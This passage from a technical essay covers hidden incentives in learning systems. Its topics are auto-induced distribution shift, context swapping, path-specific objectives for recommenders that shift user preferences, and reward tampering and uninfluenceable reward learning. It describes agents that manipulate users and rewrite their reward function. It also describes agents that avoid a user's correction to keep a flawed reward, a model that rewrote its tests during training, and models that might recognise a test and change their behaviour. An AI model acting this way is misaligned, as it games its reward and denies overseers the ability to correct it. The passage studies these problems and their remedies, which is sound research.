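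This happens partly because selection takes place after several steps, when earlier actions have already affected the reward. But learners also failed at T = 1, where selection follows every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them, A, switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies A over another learner, B. On the next step, B earns 1/2 because its last move was to cooperate, while A earns −1/2. If we continue the example for one more step, A and B both earn −1/2, the three cooperators earn 0, and selection starts to overwrite the defectors. A learner that keeps defecting gains on the first step and loses on every later one. Learners that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, so ranking them by one step's reward favours them, even though the ranking ignores rewards from other steps.

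Two further experiments separated these explanations. One used REINFORCE for the outer loop as well, which is the part of training that works on top of the learners' own updates. This outer loop maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so a longer time scale is enough to cause failure.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here means that the learner kept an average of the rewards each action had brought and took the action with the higher average, except on one step in ten, when it acted at random. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that mostly repeats itself mostly gets the −1/2 for defecting twice and the 0 for cooperating twice, which can make the two averages nearly equal. In 10 of 30 runs, both averages stayed near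 −0.07 and the learner cooperated most of the time, around 80–90% in the runs shown in detail. In the other 20, it settled on defecting.

The learner failed only when the experimenters gave it one artificial memory of defecting twice and set the initial state to "cooperated". Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The rate of one in three therefore doesn't show how often ordinary Q-learning would fail, although some failures did persist through runs of 50,000 steps.

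### Why a discount factor of zero is not enough

The discount factor γ affects only the inner loop, which adjusts each learner using its own rewards. The outer loop has a separate objective, in which a directed path runs from a learner's parameters, through its early actions and the resulting states, to the reward used for selection. The designers have cut this path only in the inner loop's objective. The actor-critic systems discussed earlier have a similar structure, because the incentive there belongs to the actor and critic together and not to either alone.

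The outer loop can also be a human decision. Suppose a company trains several myopic recommenders, runs each for three months and keeps the one with the most loyal readers. Its managers are then selecting by later performance, and a recommender that happened to make its readers more predictable has a better chance of being kept. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which discusses these experiments, therefore calls for a detailed account of the whole training process before anyone concludes that a system has no incentive to optimise beyond the current episode.

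People disagree about what such selection produces. *Non-myopia stories* describes an outer loop that selects models by the number of stamps they collect over many days, and concludes that it would favour models that maximise stamps over the whole period. One commenter objected that it would yield only habits like those that earned stamps in the past. The reply was that a model which plans ahead would outperform one with fixed habits, so selection would eventually favour planning. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't settle this, because a policy made of one number cannot plan, so when such a learner fails, selection can only have favoured a habit.

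### Moving learners between copies of the environment

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which leaves the rewards and the selection rule alone and changes where each learner acts. It needs N learners and N copies of the environment, and it works as follows:

1. Each learner observes its own copy, acts, and receives a reward.
2. All the learners move on to another copy, in a fixed rotation.
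3. Each learner now acts in a state that a different learner has left behind. Any benefit from its own last action goes to whichever learner has taken its place.
4. The rotation continues. If N is larger than T, selection comes round before any learner has returned to a copy it has already visited.

In the example of the five cooperators, this reverses the outcome, and defection spreads as the designers intended. After defecting, A moves to a copy where another learner has just cooperated, and earns 1/2 again. The learner that moves to A's old copy and cooperates there earns −1, so selection overwrites it with a copy of a defector.

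In the experiments, context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the plain learners' level. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, all runs passed.

Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted form of their policy baseline. The method cuts the arrow from a learner's action to the state it will face next, and imputes the state that another learner has produced in another copy of the environment. The other learners' behaviour serves as the default policy, so there is no need to simulate what that policy would have produced.

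Context swapping cuts every effect that a learner's action has on its own next state, because it doesn't divide the environment into delicate and robust state. This avoids the identification problem of the previous section, since only one-step effects remain. It also removes the learner's reason to invest in useful ways. An agent that needed several steps to reach the ice cream would gain nothing by taking the first one, because another agent would be in its place when the reward came.

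### Returning learners and diverging copies

A learner that rotates through K copies returns to each one every K steps, so, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, rotation only weakens the control incentive. This limitation doesn't show in the prisoner's dilemma, because the state depends only on the last move, which another learner made. Changes in people's tastes last longer. If a change faded by a tenth at each step, about 12% of it would remain after twenty steps, and an outer loop that judged learners over a longer period could still reward the learner that caused it.

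The copies also become less alike over time. A proper policy baseline restarts from the present state at each decision, but context swapping only makes the copies alike at the beginning, so a learner may later be moved to users with a quite different history and give them the wrong recommendations. Krueger and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for their simulated news recommender for this reason, and it did not noticeably reduce the shift there. Restarting every copy from the present state would solve the problem in a simulator, but a company can't duplicate its actual readers.

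Similarity between the learners creates a further difficulty. Population-based training keeps overwriting some learners with copies of others, so a learner may inherit a state from a copy of itself. The imputed value then depends on the policy in training, which Farquhar and colleagues' conditions exclude. This may partly explain why some cooperation survived in the small population, though the experiments don't establish it.

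Copies of a learner could matter even without an outer loop. Functional decision theory holds that an agent should choose as if it were also determining the choices of every agent that reasons the same way. *Implicit meta-learining may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that a myopic system that had learned to follow this theory might sacrifice accuracy on one example to make later examples more predictable, because it would be cooperating with future copies of itself. Context swapping would not prevent this if the replacement learner reasoned the same way.

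### Language models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published results of the test on a language model from 2025 or 2026. One of the test's designers proposed such an experiment in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* but reported no results. The test was built to compare learning algorithms, and it is unclear how to give a finished model the myopic goal. An experimenter could state the goal in the prompt, but the answer might then depend on the wording, and a model that cooperated might only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. The proposal's preferred method is to train the model further on the game, with myopic rewards, and to treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence of danger. But the original paper is probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

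*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* argues that ordinary training would discourage a model from trying to change the distribution of its future tasks. The attempt would lower the model's current score, because it uses up actions and a monitor might punish it. The post allows that this pressure may be weak or absent in some training set-ups.

Recent work shows that the inputs and outputs of language models affect each other. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot to train a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction. If each round of training uses reactions from people whom the previous version has influenced, the chatbot's past behaviour helps determine its later reward. The paper reports that the predicted reactions sometimes penalised justified refusals, but it did not test whether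 the chatbot gained by changing its users. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) measured what happens when models train repeatedly on generated text. Political bias grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the lean of the human data. This is an auto-induced shift, but the experiments give no sign that the models benefited from it.

For the outer loop, how laboratories choose between models matters more. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reports that users' prompts change over time and that early interactions shape how people use a model later. It also describes laboratories testing a candidate model by replaying recorded conversations from deployment. In a replay the user's earlier messages are already fixed, so the candidate gets no credit for any change it would have caused in them. A laboratory that chose between candidates by how users behaved after months of live use would reopen the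 causal path from a model's effect on users to its selection.

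## A recommender and its users' preferences

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The simulation has 10 user types and 10 article types. Each user type has preferences, which set the probability of a click on each article type, and a loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit. At every step, a small neural network chooses articles for 10 visitors. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that user type more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in the type of article they saw, whether or not they clicked.

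The researchers trained a population of networks in 20 copies of this environment for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Each network learned from the clicks it received, and population-based training selected among the networks every ten steps. This selection favours a network whose predictable users visit more often and become even more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust. In their view, a service may win loyal users by serving them well, but it shouldn't try to change what they like. They made the cut in the score that selection uses, which now counted the clicks a network would get from users with imputed preferences. They imputed these in three ways:

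- The fixed state used the preferences users had at the start of the run.
- The policy baseline simulated the preferences users would have developed if a program had picked articles uniformly at random.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three reduced drift by a similar amount compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The paper plots the reduction as curves and gives no summary figure. Accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the designers intended, since they had left that path open. Computing the imputed scores added less than 15% to training time.

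Context swapping seemed to reduce drift as well at first, because moving between environments slowed the networks' learning. But it also kept the networks from fitting one population of users too closely. This eventually made them more accurate, and by the end preferences had drifted further.

### Drift without an incentive

Preferences also drifted when the articles were random. A random recommender has no incentives, but users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. Drift was faster when users saw the same topic more often, as they do with an accurate recommender. Suppose a user sees 100 articles and each adds 0.003, the simulation's update rate, to their interest in its topic, for a total increase of 0.3. A random recommender spreads that increase over ten topics, about 0.03 for each, while an accurate one adds nearly all of it to the user's favourite topic.

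This probably also explains why the cut reduced accuracy so little. In the earlier example with two feeds, the cut lost many clicks because the narrow feed gained clicks only by changing the user. In the simulation, showing people what they already like gets clicks without needing to change them, but it is also the main cause of drift. The cut removes the extra reward for drift, but the networks are still rewarded for the recommendations that cause it.

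It is also unclear how much users' preferences should drift. In the ice-cream example, Farquhar and colleagues could check the agent against a reward with the missing penalty added. They offer no such check for the recommender because they don't know what it ought to do to its users' preferences.

The simulated preferences lack stability, which the method relies on to keep side effects harmless. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but manipulable, meaning easy to harm on purpose, to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also draw a parallel with computer security. Making people type the name of a repository before they delete it prevents accidents but won't stop an intruder, whereas a secret password helps with both. Their method suits systems that are protected against accidents but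 not against intruders.

One case of ordinary behaviour harming something is enough to show that it is unstable. Stability is much harder to show, because if an agent can harm something deliberately, it might also take the same actions for unrelated reasons. A claim of stability therefore has to be about the behaviour likely to occur in practice, and only observation can support it.

### Are political beliefs stable?

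Farquhar and colleagues give a person's political beliefs as an example of something delicate, and suggest that these beliefs may also be fairly stable because most people can think critically and independently while influences pull them in many directions. They offer this as a hypothesis and cite no measurements.

Evidence about persuasion doesn't directly test stability. If a system told to change people's minds succeeds, that shows beliefs can be manipulated, which the method already assumes. This makes removing the incentive more important, but it doesn't show what happens when a system has no such aim. To test stability, researchers would need a recommender selected for something other than changing minds, such as clicks predicted from users' original tastes, and a comparison group who saw random posts or none. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced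 Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that no one had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

The two properties are still related, because the more kinds of message can change someone's mind, the more likely a system choosing messages for another reason will happen to choose one that does. Strong evidence of persuasion should therefore make us less confident of stability, though it doesn't refute it.

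The argument from competing influences assumes that people meet influences from many directions, but a recommender determines which influences reach them. Beliefs that stay stable when a person reads varied news may shift when the recommender has learned to show one side. The hypothesis is therefore most doubtful where a recommender supplies much of what a person reads.

### When another variable carries the same information

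Some side effects are systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that the posts a user finds most interesting, given their present views, are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender scored on the user's present views would choose exactly these posts, and so would radicalise the user as reliably as a system designed to do so.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a different problem, in which the recommender's model of the user undoes the cut. They discuss a mobile game in which a matchmaker pairs a new player with a stronger opponent, in the hope that the player will lose and buy the opponent's expensive weapon. To stop the matchmaker from profiting by distorting the player's ranking of the weapons, the designers have it predict purchases as if the player kept their original ranking.

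In the first version of the example, the weapons are a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is no better but costs more. Fighting either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful. With the ranking held fixed, the matchmaker predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one, so skill and ranking change together:

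| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | longsword | equal, as before | longsword |
| Mace | mace | mace ranked higher | mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking imputed | mace | equal, as before | never observed |

The matchmaker needs the third row to compute its score, but its data contain only the first two, which fit equally well whether purchases follow the ranking or skill. If purchases follow the ranking, the player in the third row buys the longsword and the cut works. If they follow skill, the player buys the mace, and the matchmaker chooses the mace-wielding opponent, as it would have without the cut. In that case, skill acts as a proxy for the ranking. Carey and colleagues had warned that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy.

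This problem differs from that of the recanting witness because skill and ranking are separate effects of the match. Experiments could determine the answer if the two sometimes varied independently, but here they never do. More data may help, but perhaps only if it includes very unusual players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The matchmaker might then base its treatment of every player on this one.

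Replying under the post, the group that had introduced control incentives agreed that an agent can still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive on it. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that this was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

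Cuts can still work despite the mace example, as a case from another commenter shows. A site plans a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but doing so makes them so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Panda posts get an average of 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for cat posts. With the user's interests held fixed, the panda posts score only about 0.66, so the site shows cats. The cut works because the panda posts' only advantage comes from changing the user.

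### Impact incentives

Instrumental control incentives leave out side effects by definition. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way without any such incentive being present. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces a second concept, the impact incentive, that covers influence of both kinds. It compares the agent with a baseline policy π′ and needs a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

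E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c

for some setting of the model's random terms. A control incentive depends on whether the agent gains through its effect on W. An impact incentive depends only on whether doing well leads the agent to make W different from what it would have been under the baseline.

A control incentive requires a path in the graph from the action through W to utility. An impact incentive is possible whenever W and utility are both downstream of the action, even on separate branches.

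Because of the cut, the recommender trained with imputed tastes has no control incentive over the user's real tastes. But the posts still affect both the real tastes and the score, so an impact incentive is possible.

Whether there is an impact incentive depends on the numbers for the two feeds. With the original numbers, the trained recommender chose the mixed feed, which is also the baseline, so the distance was 0. In the version where the narrow feed suited present tastes slightly better, tastes moved by 0.5, which is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.5.

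To rule out impact incentives from the graph alone, the designers would have to stop the posts from affecting either the user's tastes or the score. They cannot stop the posts from affecting tastes, and if the posts did not affect the score, the recommender would have nothing to optimise. Carey notes that proposals to penalise an agent's impact can be understood as limiting the size of the impact incentive.

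### Freezing the user's tastes

A simpler remedy is to learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this proposal to Everitt and colleagues and classify it as a path-specific objective with a fixed state.

The frozen model must not include the effects of earlier posts. If it had learned that people who see one panda post click on the next, it would reintroduce the forbidden path. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. The commenter who gave the panda example objected that posts aren't independent in practice, and that one post per user leaves little data to learn from. A real service also has to infer a user's tastes from those of similar users, which makes it hard to separate the user's original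 tastes from those they acquired on the site.

Freezing preferences also causes problems when people change for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user, Charlie, wants at the outset and then train it to satisfy those wants. If Charlie initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them.

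Updating the model lets the system respond to changes that have already happened, but it doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. When asked again, a user whom the system has kept in one state may say that they want to stay in it.

### Penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a recommender will change its users' preferences and penalising changes that differ from those the designers trust. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model predicts a user's next preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into a prediction of what the user will choose from a list of items. By repeating this step, the designers can simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender they haven't released.

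The designers then list some "safe shifts" in preferences. One is no change from the initial preferences. Another is the "natural" change that would occur if users received random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is the value users get from the chosen items with their actual preferences, minus the value they would have got from the same items with the safe preferences.

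Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who become easier to predict if their tastes move to certain places, which gives a far-sighted recommender a reason to move them there. These are the average total scores when the researchers had access to the true rules of the simulation:

| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
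|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement from the users it had changed, but it showed them items that their earlier selves would have disliked. The penalty largely corrected this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a reduction the paper calls slight.

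The result roughly held when the researchers had to rely on the learned model of users. The recommender trained in simulation with the penalty had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the one trained without it. Estimates from the learned model were accurate enough to rank the two correctly, but the estimate for the second was 7.17, more than twice its true value, which made that recommender look much less harmful than it was.

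This method partly resembles a path-specific objective, although it is called a penalty. In training, Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to three values, measured by the user's actual preferences, initial preferences, and preferences under random recommendations. The first is ordinary reward. The second is the score of a fixed-state objective, and the third is the score of a policy baseline with a random default, which Farquhar and colleagues also used. Because the first term keeps the path through the user's tastes open, the control incentive remains, and the other two terms have to outweigh it.

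Adding the two safe scores to the ordinary reward may not change the recommender's choice. With the original numbers for the two feeds, and with both kinds of safe tastes at 0.2, the narrow feed scores 33 + 13 + 13 = 59 and the mixed feed scores 18 + 18 + 18 = 54. The recommender still picks the narrow feed, although it would pick the mixed feed under a purely path-specific score. It would switch to the mixed feed only if the weights on the two safe scores added up to more than 3, with ordinary reward counted once.

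If the narrow feed suits present tastes slightly better than the mixed feed, no positive weights on the three scores can prevent the shift in tastes, because the narrow feed scores higher on all three. A penalty on the change in tastes could still prevent it. Here the narrow feed brings 25 extra clicks and moves tastes by 0.5, so the penalty would need to exceed 50 clicks per unit of change.

Penalties can also fall on harmless and welcome changes. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will sometimes penalise a recommender that does no harm. Unlike a baseline of initial preferences, the natural baseline allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But if a user discovers jazz through the recommender and is glad of it, the method could still penalise the recommender, because a random feed might never have led the user to jazz. A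 path-specific objective would neither reward nor penalise the recommender for the discovery.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers set up the environment so that the recommender would gain from manipulating them. The method also assumes a rule for how people choose given their preferences. Real people may follow a different rule, and their preferences may depend on beliefs about much more than which items are available.

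### Which preferences should count

Both remedies require someone to decide which of a person's possible preferences to use in judging the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that no general answer is satisfactory. Their model extends the Markov decision process by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly because of the system's actions.

In the main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. No policy is best by the standards of both Bob's original self, who would rather never see this material, and his converted self, who would always want it.

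They compare eight objectives that a designer might use:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at that moment | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | those the person ends up with | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | those the person starts with | can lock people in, or lead them into a life they come to dislike |
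| Natural shifts reward | those the person would have had without the system | gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | those of the moment, provided they develop as they would without the system | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | those of the moment, looking one step ahead | permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
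| Privileged reward | one set that the designers consider correct | designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still move people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | all those the person could come to have | often permits only inaction |

The last objective allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system has to pick one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

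These results are counterexamples, so they show that each objective fails in some situation, but not how often it would fail in a particular product. The examples are small, and their results depend on the numbers chosen. Carroll and colleagues also note that some of the examples can be retold, with the same mathematics, so that the influence looks desirable. If so, no formula that uses only the mathematical structure can always separate good influence from bad, and designers have to make some of these judgements themselves.

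The scheme also covers training on people's feedback. Carroll and colleagues place the standard method for language models close to final reward, because people rate a response after reading it and may rate it higher if it flatters or misleads them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which trained on predicted "Love" reactions, seems closer to myopic reward if each response earns credit only for the reaction to it. A developer who counted a user's reactions over a long relationship would be moving towards real-time reward, where changing the user can increase the model's reward.

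Carroll and colleagues classify path-specific objectives, along with their own earlier penalty, under the category "natural shifts reward". This classification fits the policy and state baselines best. A model frozen at the start belongs under "initial reward".

The placement doesn't contradict the proof that a path-specific objective removes the control incentive, because Carroll and colleagues define incentives more broadly. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would under inaction. This is close to Carey's impact incentive with inaction as the baseline, and a path-specific objective can leave such an incentive in place.

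Their example of a poet shows how much harm this can do. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. Without the assistant's influence he would keep his ambition, so his natural preferences favour encouraging him, and an assistant scored on them does so. Scoring the assistant on his actual preferences would include his later misery, at −10 for every step he remained a poet. The cut removes this penalty along with the incentive to manipulate him.

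Farquhar and colleagues' version would limit the damage somewhat, because it starts again from the person's present state at each decision. Once Derek had become a poet and hated it, an assistant using this version would be scored on that dislike and would have no reason to keep encouraging him. But it would already have led him into a life he dislikes, and its score would not have penalized it for doing so.

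## A reward process the agent can alter

The simulated recommender could change its users, but not the rule that turned clicks into reward. Such a rule is usually a computer program, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that produces an agent's reward. The term excludes cases where an agent exploits a badly designed reward function without altering it.

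In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, which give the reward per step for every rock and every diamond in the goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the numbers start out the wrong way round. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects them. Each number also has its own square on the grid, and the agent flips the number by stepping there. With one rock and one diamond available, the rewards per step are:

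| In the goal area | Numbers at the start (rock +1, diamond −1) | Numbers the user wants (rock −1, diamond +1) | Both numbers at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1 and pushes in both objects. It receives 2 per step for a result that the user values at 0. A directed path runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to the reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over that function.

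The agent can corrupt the reward function directly by stepping on the squares that rewrite it, or indirectly by walking around the user. The latter is feedback tampering, which is interference with the information people use to set or train the function. Securing the computer might prevent direct rewriting, but it might not prevent feedback tampering, because the feedback comes from people the agent interacts with.

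In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents were unable to tamper seriously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has since pointed to weak forms of tampering by leading AI systems in engineered scenarios. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that turned to rewriting its tests during training when correct solutions earned too little reward.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

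Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. His solution was for the program to judge simulated futures by the reward function in force when it makes the decision. An agent deciding at step k then maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state at a later step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step. This cuts the arrow from later reward functions to later rewards, and the imputed value is the present function. Farquhar and colleagues class it as a fixed-state objective. An agent that starts with the wrong numbers now gains nothing by setting the diamond's number to +1, because it would still count a diamond as −1.

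However, the later reward function also determines the agent's later actions. Once the user corrects the numbers, the agent will push the rock back out and bring in the diamond, which is the worst result under its original reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that deal with this differently.

The first design takes later changes to its reward function into account when it plans. The agent's present action can still affect the reward, as measured by its current function, by changing the later function and so the later action and state. If the function stays the same, the agent can expect 1 per step for a rock. If the user corrects it, the agent will later bring in the diamond instead, which the current function scores as −1. The agent therefore walks round the user, leaves the two squares alone and gathers rocks. It has an incentive to preserve its reward function,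 whether that means protecting a good function from accidents or a bad one from correction.

In the second design, the agent ignores later changes to its reward function and chooses as if it would follow its present function at every later step. This cuts a second arrow, from later reward functions to later actions, and assumes instead that the later actions will be the best ones under the present function. No path to reward now passes through the later functions, so the agent has no incentive to preserve or change its reward function. In the example, the agent sets off for the rocks, passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

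This good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. The agent has no reason to seek the user out, so it would miss the correction if the shortest route to a rock led elsewhere. It also has no reason to avoid the two number squares, so it would cross one if the shortest route did. As with users' tastes, removing the incentive helps only if the agent is unlikely to do damage by accident.

Some standard algorithms may already resemble one of these two designs. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, plan around changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next step, may ignore them.

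Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the general idea into a practical training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current reward estimates and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

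The paper's version of the grid has a switch that makes each rock appear to be worth +10. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, here and in six other environments. The new method needs some initial experience free of tampering, which for the grid came from a copy without the switch. Each check also requires two extra rounds of training and a set of simulated runs.

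Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates of true return are off by at most ε, an experience it accepts can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε. But the method shares a weakness with the design that plans around changes. If the initial rewards had wrongly favoured rocks, the user's correction would have led to a policy that scored worse by the old estimates, so the same rule would have rejected the correction.

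### Learning a reward function without steering it

An agent that expects corrections could plan for them by maximising whatever reward function it is going to learn, but it might then try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1, because banking is easier to do well in. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

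The child asks the mother and gets 10. If asking her takes away 1 point, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that would follow from asking the father. The child gives up the point to choose the goal and learns nothing from her answer. For either career taken separately, asking her lowers the reward, from 10 to 9 for a future banker and from 1 to 0 for a future doctor.

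Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process should meet. It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same under every policy:

E[R | policy π] = E[R | policy π′] for all π and π′

This has to hold from every point in the agent's history onwards. The child's process doesn't meet this condition, because asking the mother always yields the banker's reward function and asking the father always yields the doctor's.

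The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which possible world μ the agent is in, and the agent's history h serves only as evidence about that:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible worlds

The child's process would meet this condition if the parents always agreed. Asking either parent would then reveal a fact settled beforehand.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable one. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose side is decided by a coin toss, which also decides which side it should want to win. Before the toss, the player can arrange to want its opponent to win instead, and it does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable because each reward function keeps a probability of one half.

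Every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible worlds. This doesn't help the chess player's designers, because the equivalent process may learn something they didn't mean to teach. In the career example, it can involve odd mixtures such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

### What the user would have said

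Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent uses the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to follow the instructions in an envelope. If someone will write the instructions an hour from now, the agent can write them itself. But if the agent must follow the instructions that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging instructions doesn't change which ones it must follow.

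To cut the path from the agent's actions to its reward function, designers can impute the function that would have resulted from the default policy and score the agent with that. This is a policy baseline applied to the reward function. The agent still has an incentive to find out what that function would have been, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

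Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid, with money one step above the agent, a stethoscope one step below, the father one step away on one side and the mother two steps away on the other. Every step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody counts each career's reward at half weight. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct reward function is the one she would name. Both agents learned by Q-learning, over 1,000 runs:

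| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the correct function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a separate coin toss | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

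In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes steps getting an answer it could already predict, because the answer counts only once the mother has given it. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its score. The counterfactual agent doesn't waste those steps or avoid the question.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the experimenters used its default policy to define the correct answer. If the default had been to ask the father, the same construction would have made his answer the correct one. Before the agent starts, designers have to decide whose feedback should count and under what circumstances.

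They also need a model of what would have happened under the default policy. An agent can learn one if the process that produces feedback works the same way in the real and the imagined case, but using the model may take a lot of computation.

The agent also loses the benefit of feedback prompted by its own actions. Suppose the default policy on the rocks-and-diamonds grid is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can correctly predict that the user would tell it to gather diamonds. If it then breaks a vase on its way to a diamond and the user tells it to avoid vases, it may ignore the instruction, because the user would have had no reason to give it if the agent had followed the default policy. This is a serious drawback if the designers expect to learn what they want by watching the agent work.

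Everitt and colleagues also discuss direct learning, which doesn't need a default policy. The agent's reward depends directly on what the user wants, which is fixed but hidden, and the user's feedback is only evidence of it. The design cuts the arrow from feedback to reward and replaces it with the agent's estimate of what the user wants. On the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user first and then gathers diamonds.

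The agent keeps an incentive to make the feedback more informative, which is usually welcome. But it never observes the user's real wishes, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to them. The designers have to specify that relation in advance, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

Uninfluenceable learning lets the agent prepare for corrections, but makes it harder for people to change their minds about how it should learn. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people will later replace that process. People can then replace the process, and the agent has no reason to resist.

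### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

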